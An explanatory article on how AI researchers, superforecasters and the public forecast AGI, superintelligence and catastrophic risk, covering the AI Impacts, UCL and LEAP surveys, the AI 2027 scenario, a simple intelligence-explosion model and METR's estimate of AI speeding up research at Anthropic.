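### Superintelligence, good outcomes and bad ones

The surveys ask separately about the step from HLMI to superintelligence. In 2023 AI Impacts asked how likely machines were to be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 60%. The typical researcher therefore expected superintelligence to follow HLMI eventually, but not suddenly. Another question described a feedback loop in which AI speeds up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years. Of the 299 people who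 answered, 29% thought the argument for such a loop was likely to be correct, 47% thought it unlikely, and the rest gave it about an even chance.

Most respondents also divided their expectations about the long-run result. They had 100 percentage points to share among five outcomes of HLMI.

| Long-run effect of HLMI on humanity | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 23% |
| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
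| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |

The average probability respondents gave to each extreme outcome is about twice the median, because a minority thought these outcomes very likely. Thirty-eight per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Among those with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave it at least a 5% chance, close to the 58% among all respondents.

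Expecting powerful AI sooner does not necessarily make people more afraid of it. Between 2022 and 2023, the date researchers forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer, but the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The average combined probability of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes also fell slightly.

When AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. They agreed more about safety research, which 70% wanted society to prioritise more, up from 49% in 2016.

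### A different question about worry

A survey by University College London (UCL) seems to contradict these results. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked researchers to say in their own words what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer (11%), followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). Of the 4,260 people in the final sample, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks.

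The two findings are compatible. The UCL figure shows that few researchers put extinction first, but it doesn't measure how many think it possible. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still name misinformation as the main worry because it is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents said that false information spread with AI deserved substantial or extreme concern.

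The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes reading and coding thousands of them by hand. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, with separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together these come to about 10%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category, which would make worries about advanced AI about as common as worries about malicious use. But for a fair comparison the other categories should be merged too, and Karanam counts nearly 25% of answers as being about some kind of misuse or careless use.

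Each team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts, which they describe as focused on existential risk, treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They argue that asking for the probability of extinction puts that subject in people's minds and leaves no room for other ways of seeing risk. AI Impacts replies that the UCL survey had a 4% response rate, left out a fifth of the completed questionnaires and reported no effort to measure whether respondents were typical.

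UCL's reported response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. Of those invited, about 5% finished UCL's survey and 13% finished the one by AI Impacts, which paid its respondents. Both rates are low enough that the people who replied may differ from those who did not.

AI Impacts has better evidence that selective participation did not create its 5% figure. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few people can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. Only 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median probability of extinction or a similar disaster was still 5%. Worried activists are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but it rests partly on guesses by people who had barely considered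 the matter.

### Inside and outside the companies

Interviews can help explain why people hold their views, which surveys do poorly. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were at universities. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly.

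The researchers disagreed about how hard it would be to build AI that does AI research. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path through steady improvement in coding. University researchers more often expected major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with the rare idea that changes a field, partly because even experts cannot recognise such an idea in advance.

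The interviewees offered several explanations for the divide. Company researchers see new models before anyone else, and one recalled hearing many arguments that progress would stop, which later turned out to be false. Their managers encourage them to discuss recursive self-improvement, while a doctoral student said that academics who raise it risk "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies depend on investors, so they have a reason to exaggerate. Some company researchers also pointed to self-selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the companies.

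If company staff are more confident because they have seen more, outsiders should move towards their view. But if the companies simply hire people who were already confident, the agreement among their staff is not much evidence for that view. The interviews cannot distinguish between these explanations. Following the same researchers from university into companies would be a better test.

The interviews also cannot show how common each view is. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. The team found seven participants through their publications on subjects such as recursive self-improvement and ten through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample overrepresents people who take the idea seriously. The team used Claude, a model made by one of the companies in the study, to sort the participants' positions.

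One of them, a professor from China, said that people there thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away. Yet in every round of the larger AI Impacts survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than those who took theirs in North America. In 2016, those who studied in Asia gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who studied in North America. Both observations may be true, because the professor was describing reactions on social media, and people can expect HLMI without expecting an intelligence explosion to follow.

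Company staff are also underrepresented in the large surveys. In 2023, people working in industry were 61% as common among AI Impacts' respondents as among those who did not reply. If the interviews are a good guide, this could have made the survey's forecasts somewhat too late, but probably not by much, because Grace and colleagues found no clear link between most such characteristics and people's answers about HLMI.

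### Self-selection into safety work

People who work on AI safety give earlier dates than the field as a whole. In a February 2026 survey of 59 AI safety leaders, the median year for AGI was 2033, 14 years before AI Impacts' date for HLMI. The safety leaders had seen more than two further years of progress, which explains part of the difference. AGI is also usually a lower bar than HLMI, which may explain another part.

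Self-selection probably accounts for some of the rest. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to spend a career making it safe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Safety researchers averaged 1.86, while academics and engineers averaged around 3. Safety researchers may also worry more because they know more about the subject, so self-selection doesn't make them wrong. But a poll of safety leaders measures the opinion of people who had already found the case for early AGI persuasive, or at least worth acting on.

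### Whether scaling will be enough

One of the most sceptical results comes from the 2025 panel report of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of the 475 people surveyed, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues, who cite the result, add that 77% would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than pursue AGI directly.

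The question behind the 76% figure was about a method and gave no date, but people often quote the figure as if it meant that three-quarters of researchers doubt AGI is coming. LeCun, for example, would side with the majority, although he expects machines to match people in all domains one day. Tech Brew (2025) reported another survey of AI researchers, in which 51% said that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. That question gave no date either. A researcher who expects AGI to come from a method that nobody has developed yet could agree with both majorities.

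Researchers' opinions about methods also have a mixed record. Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents which approaches would contribute most to HLMI, allowing multiple answers. Cognitive science came first, with 48%. Only 40% chose artificial neural networks and 36% chose large datasets, the combination behind today's language models. Deep learning had only just begun to succeed when they answered, but the fact that 60% did not choose neural networks is a reason not to treat the AAAI result as conclusive about what current methods can do.

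## A panel that compares experts, superforecasters and the public

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has put the same questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. This makes it possible to compare their answers, which surveys of AI researchers alone don't allow. The institute had already run a forecasting tournament in 2022 and a study of why opposed camps disagree about AI risk.

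*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. The institute chose prominent people whom a government might consult, so they are not a random sample of any profession. The panel also includes about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, most of whom qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The institute weights the public's answers to match the US population, but many of these people had been keen participants in earlier research and may follow the news more closely than most people do.

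Panellists receive a new set of questions, called a wave, about once a month, and the institute plans to continue until 2028. The typical expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three waves. Many questions concern measurable events within a few years, such as a score on a mathematics test, so the institute will eventually be able to tell which group was most accurate.

### What the comparison can show

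Experts know more about AI, while superforecasters have more practice at turning evidence into probabilities. In the first three waves, superforecasters expected only slightly less progress than experts did. This is some reassurance about the experts, because the gap should be much larger if their forecasts came from enthusiasm for their own field, though both groups could be making the same mistake. The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%.

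Murphy and colleagues also compared computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists with one another. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, not far above the 5% that chance alone would produce. The result seems to conflict with the interviews by Field and colleagues, in which company researchers saw a clearer path to automated AI research than academics did. But only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked at one of five leading AI companies, so the panel provides little evidence about the people who build the most advanced systems.

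Individual experts disagreed far more than the professions did. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%. AI met this condition in November 2026 with the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the seven. Few of the experts who gave a 60% chance by 2040 can have thought it likely within about a year, though the early result doesn't make their forecast wrong.

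### A date for AGI, and its condition

The panel's most quoted dates come from Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AGI means a commercially available AI system that meets two criteria:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The standard is how well people did these tasks in 2025.
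- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote to the same article words the definition differently, as a commercial system that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks might leave out whole occupations. Panellists presumably saw the detailed criteria rather than this footnote.

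This standard is easier than HLMI in some ways, since HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people, but harder in another, because a system that exists only in a laboratory would not count. LEAP's dates therefore can't confirm or contradict the 2047 that Grace and colleagues reported for HLMI, even though the dates look similar.

The institute asked panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen, assuming that it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen. On timing, the median expert gave a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

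The 2050 figure assumes that the panel will recognise AGI this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives the overall probability.

| By | Chance, assuming AGI before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. If the probability rises steadily between those years, the experts' overall median is around 2057. By the same reasoning, superforecasters gave AGI about a 40% chance by 2047.

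These results are approximate because they multiply medians, and the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Suppose three experts give AGI a 95%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 90%, 20% and 50% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall chances for 2050 are about 86%, 16% and 20%, with a median of only 20%. The error disappears if the people who are surest of AGI also expect it soonest, because the same person then gives the median answer to both questions. That pattern seems likely, so these results are probably close.

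### How important AI will be

Wave 8 also repeated a question from the first wave about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panellists assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale that the American forecaster Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Level 7 is for a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, Level 8 for a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 for a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10, for the epoch, is for changes comparable with the rise of humans.

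On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching Level 8, 24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same figures, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Superintelligence would presumably belong at Level 10, which describes an impact as important as the appearance of our species. Experts therefore thought an impact on that scale unlikely by 2040, but they did not dismiss the possibility.

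The institute compared the answers of people who took part in both waves, nine months apart. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', which halved the gap between them, while the public fell further behind both. In 2025, superforecasters most often chose the decade as the most likely level. By 2026, their most common choice was the century, at 43%. The share of experts who chose the century rose from 38% to 53%.

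Some participants changed their forecasts by more than these averages, in both directions. Fifteen per cent raised their forecast and 11% lowered it by more than one level. The other 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

### Forecasts that events nearly overtook

Panellists also forecast METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate instead of the more familiar 50%. The stricter standard gives much shorter horizons. For GPT-5, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as LessWrong user tdo recorded in *tdko's Shortform* (2025).

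When Wave 8 opened on April 20, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. That already exceeded the public's forecast and was within half an hour of the other two.

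For tasks that take a skilled person at least 8 hours, the median expert expected 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Going from 1.5 hours to 8 takes about 2.4 doublings. At the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027. Starting from the Mythos result, it would get there in early 2027. The superforecasters' date was therefore slightly later than the long-run trend implies. The experts' date makes sense only if they expected progress to slow considerably or doubted that METR's tests could measure such a long horizon.

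Such doubts would have been reasonable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra discusses METR's estimate that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the tests contained few very long tasks and that the researchers had often guessed how long those would take a person. The best models were also solving nearly all the tasks, which made them hard to tell apart.

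The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. METR had treated the time people need for each task as exactly known, although some estimates came from only a few attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the rate of growth. If that range applies to the Mythos result, the true figure could be from about 1.3 to 7 hours.

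Some doublings are harder than others, however. The statistician William Fithian, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons came from progress through this easier range. The best models are now past it, and beyond it each doubling adds roughly the same difficulty.

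Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. METR updated its tests in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving exponentially on some of these tasks but did worse where the work needed judgement. METR also had models design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

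These weaknesses help explain how the same experts could expect AI to complete 8-hour software tasks by 2030 and AGI to arrive decades later. Software, like mathematics, is easy to check, but LEAP's definition of AGI also covers many occupations where answers are hard to check. An expert who thinks judgement will remain difficult for AI can accept METR's whole trend and still give a late date for AGI.

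### Expected benefits and expected harm

LEAP also shows whether the groups that expect the most from AI are the ones that welcome it. Wave 8 had a question about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, covered the chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause a disaster that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The results appear in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

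| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected importance of AI by 2040 (level) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| AI's effect on the US will be somewhat or very positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Chance of a major AI disaster by 2050 (median) | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The public expected the least from AI and was the least positive about it. But the superforecasters expected slightly less of AI than the experts did and were much more positive about its effects, so believing AI will be more powerful does not by itself explain a more positive view of it.

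Superforecasters gave the highest chance of a disaster and the public the lowest, half that of the superforecasters, so the most optimistic group did not think AI safest. Optimism is compatible with a higher estimate of disaster, because an accident that kills 50 people would be terrible but still small compared with 20 years of benefits to a whole country. Members of the public may also have been thinking of something other than disasters. Only 36.9% of them expected AI to make people better at difficult decisions and 39% expected it to make people worse, while 58.3% of experts expected it to make people better. About two-thirds of both the public and the experts thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with only half of superforecasters.

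Answers to later questions show that the same expert can see both more promise and more danger in faster progress. In Wave 9 the institute asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, without either assumption, the experts' forecast was 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

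Wave 10, from June 16 to July 7, covered the benefits of AI and gave no new dates for AGI. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. Rapid progress would also reduce the combined deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 from 1.65 million to 500,000. Yet forecasters expected people to feel little better about their lives. On a scale from 0 to 10, average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 in 2025, and most groups put it at 5.5 to 5.6 in 2040, however fast AI progresses. Some panellists thought that the new wealth would not be widely shared, or that people would lose their sense of purpose.

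### The 23% that was not a probability

One result from the first wave became widely known in a form that the institute later corrected. Panellists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* therefore reported that experts gave the technology leaders' timeline a 23% chance.

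Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that panellists could not choose "none of these", although even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours, and household robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard considered this close to AGI. Someone who reads this description under the heading "slow" may conclude that faster progress is normal and raise their forecast, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

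Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that panellists had to pick the scenario that best matched reality, so anyone expecting less progress could choose the slow one. More scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers less careful. Murphy added that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. That scenario says AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, which the proofs of 2026 have since gone beyond, but robots still can't do general housework. The institute could have tested for anchoring by giving some panellists a scenario in which AI barely improves.

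A more basic problem was that the experts were asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was. Bouchard compared this with asking what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree on whether it did, so a sensible answer is close to 0% or 100%, even if the chance of an eruption is about 50%.

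Opinions about AI would be more divided, but the two numbers still differ. titotal works through examples like this one in *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*. An expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% will choose it if it doesn't. She should therefore expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of the panel to choose it. That is also her best answer under the institute's scoring rule, which penalises the square of the error. If the institute had penalised the absolute error instead, her best answer would have been 20%, the share in the more likely case, even though her belief about AI would be the same.

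Few panellists can have done this calculation in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question and answering as if it asked for the chance of rapid progress. If most panellists did the same, the 23% may be close to what experts believed after all, but we can't tell from the answers how many did.

In December 2025 the institute corrected the report and its public summary, which now give 23% as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, argued that the error had little effect on the main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the rest of the report, but pointed out that only a handful of the 18 questions concerned AI progress in general. The question affected by the error came closest to asking whether AI will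 soon transform the world.

The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the worst of this problem. It also refers to the panel's future opinion, but it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, so the 80% really is a probability. That probability may still differ from the chance that AGI will exist. For example, a panellist who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks the others will argue about it for five years should answer 2050.

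## The forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027

The median LEAP expert gave 2050 as the year for AGI. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, thinks AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 and could surpass experts in every other field soon afterwards. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) made the most explicit case for such an early date by telling a story of how an intelligence explosion might unfold.

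Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote a shorter scenario in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. It got many things wrong, but it correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million and broad controls on AI chip exports. For the new scenario, the team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind, and it has two endings, "race" and "slowdown". Any story this detailed will be wrong in places, so the plot matters less than the argument behind it.

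### The argument step by step

The argument has five steps:

1. AI takes over coding at a leading AI company. The team calls a system that can do this an Automated Coder, meaning that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
2. AI takes over the rest of the research, including the choice of which experiments to run, a skill known as research taste. At this point there is a superhuman AI researcher.
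3. AI research goes faster as a result.
4. Faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again.
5. This continues until AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The team calls such a system Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

In the scenario, the whole process from automated coding to superintelligence takes place during 2027.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that people with long timelines usually accept that AI will automate AI research but reject the final step. They think AI will need data from other fields, which even a brilliant AI researcher cannot produce just by thinking. Ege Erdil, for example, expects a much longer wait. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research has little bearing on this disagreement.

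### When a speed-up feeds itself

Even within AI research, a speed-up leads to an explosion only if new ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. A simple model shows why. Let E be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does on given hardware, and let I be all the research that has ever gone into improving it. Suppose that, in suitable units,

E = I^r

Doubling the total research makes the software four times as efficient if r is 2, but only 1.41 times as efficient if r is 0.5.

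Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, so software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research per month. Each doubling of I requires twice as much new research as the one before, but the AI doing it works 2^r times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2 ÷ 2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the next three take the times shown below.

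| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling of research input | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 6 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 1.5 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| Total time | 22.5 months | 48 months | 87 months |
| Total gain in efficiency | 256 times | 16 times | 4 times |

When r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and any number of doublings fits into two years. Nothing real can improve without limit in two years, so the model must break down at some point, though perhaps only after AI has gone far beyond human level. When r is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, so AI keeps improving but more and more slowly. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is r = 1. Nobody knows the true value of r under these conditions, because researchers have always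 had growing numbers of both colleagues and computers, and it is hard to separate their effects.

The model's biggest omission is limited computing power. Researchers need computers to test their ideas, so slow experiments can become a bottleneck. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If research input follows this formula and computing power stays fixed, 0.55r replaces r in the calculation of doubling times. An r of 2 then acts like 1.1, and each doubling takes 93% as long as the last instead of half as long. If r is below about 1.8, there is no explosion. This version may underestimate the acceleration, since companies keep buying computers and better software can reduce the computing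 power that experiments need.

The model also treats r as constant, although returns may fall as researchers use up the easiest ideas. It leaves out the months needed to train a new AI system before anyone can benefit from a better method. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added this delay to its own, much more detailed model, which lowered the estimated probability of a very fast explosion.

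### Later dates, then earlier ones

When *AI 2027* came out, the team thought 2027 was the most likely year for superintelligence to arrive, but its median forecast was later. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029. Many readers, however, took the scenario's title as a prediction that superintelligence would probably arrive by the end of 2027.

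*Introducing AI 2027*, a team member's blog post that accompanied the scenario, says that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. Other members' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggests treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that progress is faster than in about four-fifths of the possibilities.

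In February 2026, the team checked its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%.

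In the scenario, the explosion begins about 21 months after publication and ends at about 33 months. At 65% of that pace, these become 32 and 51 months, so the explosion would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly. Later data raised the 65% figure to about 75% in July and 70–90% in August.

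The argument depends mainly on how much AI speeds up AI research, so an average over so many different measures is not a very good test of it. The forecast did badly on this speed-up. The team's estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the beginning of the scenario.

Meanwhile, the team's forecasts had moved later and then earlier again. The table gives the median dates that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland forecast for an Automated Coder.

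| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The reasons included both measurements and impressions. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

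For the August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding at AI companies 2 times as fast, and that an Automated Coder would make it 20 times as fast. He also estimated that the gain, which is the speed multiple minus 1, doubled every five months. On these estimates, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

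His starting value of 2 was a compromise between a survey of Anthropic's staff, which averaged 4, and an experiment by METR, which found 1.04 to 1.2. With a starting value of 4 and the same growth, an Automated Coder arrives in autumn 2027, and with 1.2 it arrives in spring 2029. The experiment's figure was probably too low. METR (2026) explained in February that more and more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the people who gained most from it were missing.

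### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

The forecasts changed most after METR examined Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

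The estimate concerns well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and measure of success. METR based it on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make later growth look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the comparison would understate its progress.

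METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably helped in late 2025. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

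Anthropic had reached an estimate similar to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because METR was using Anthropic's data.

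### From a doubled pace to a 1.7-fold speed-up

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's figures to estimate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Two calculations give about the same answer. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace on the index, the speed-up is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72. If the causes multiply each other instead, AI's share of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or 1.15. The result depends on the accuracy of METR's two estimates. If the overall pace is actually 1.3 times the old one, the same 80% share gives a speed-up of just over 1.2.

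A speed-up of 1.7 would put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. It is also a much bigger claim than that each researcher gets 1.7 times as much done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out roughly how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to double the overall pace:

- Progress comes from more training compute as well as better software. If only the software part speeds up, it has to go about 2 to 3 times as fast.
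- Better software comes from experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments does not grow faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months it might need to be about 10.

Cotra did not work on METR's report. With a tenfold speed-up, it is as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day. This is different from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way.

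This calculation helps explain why the AI Futures Project had not expected the result. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, its August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. If coding was twice as fast in August and the gain doubled every five months, coding would be about 2.5 times as fast by mid-November, far short of 10 times, and research as a whole would have sped up less. The team considered several explanations for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

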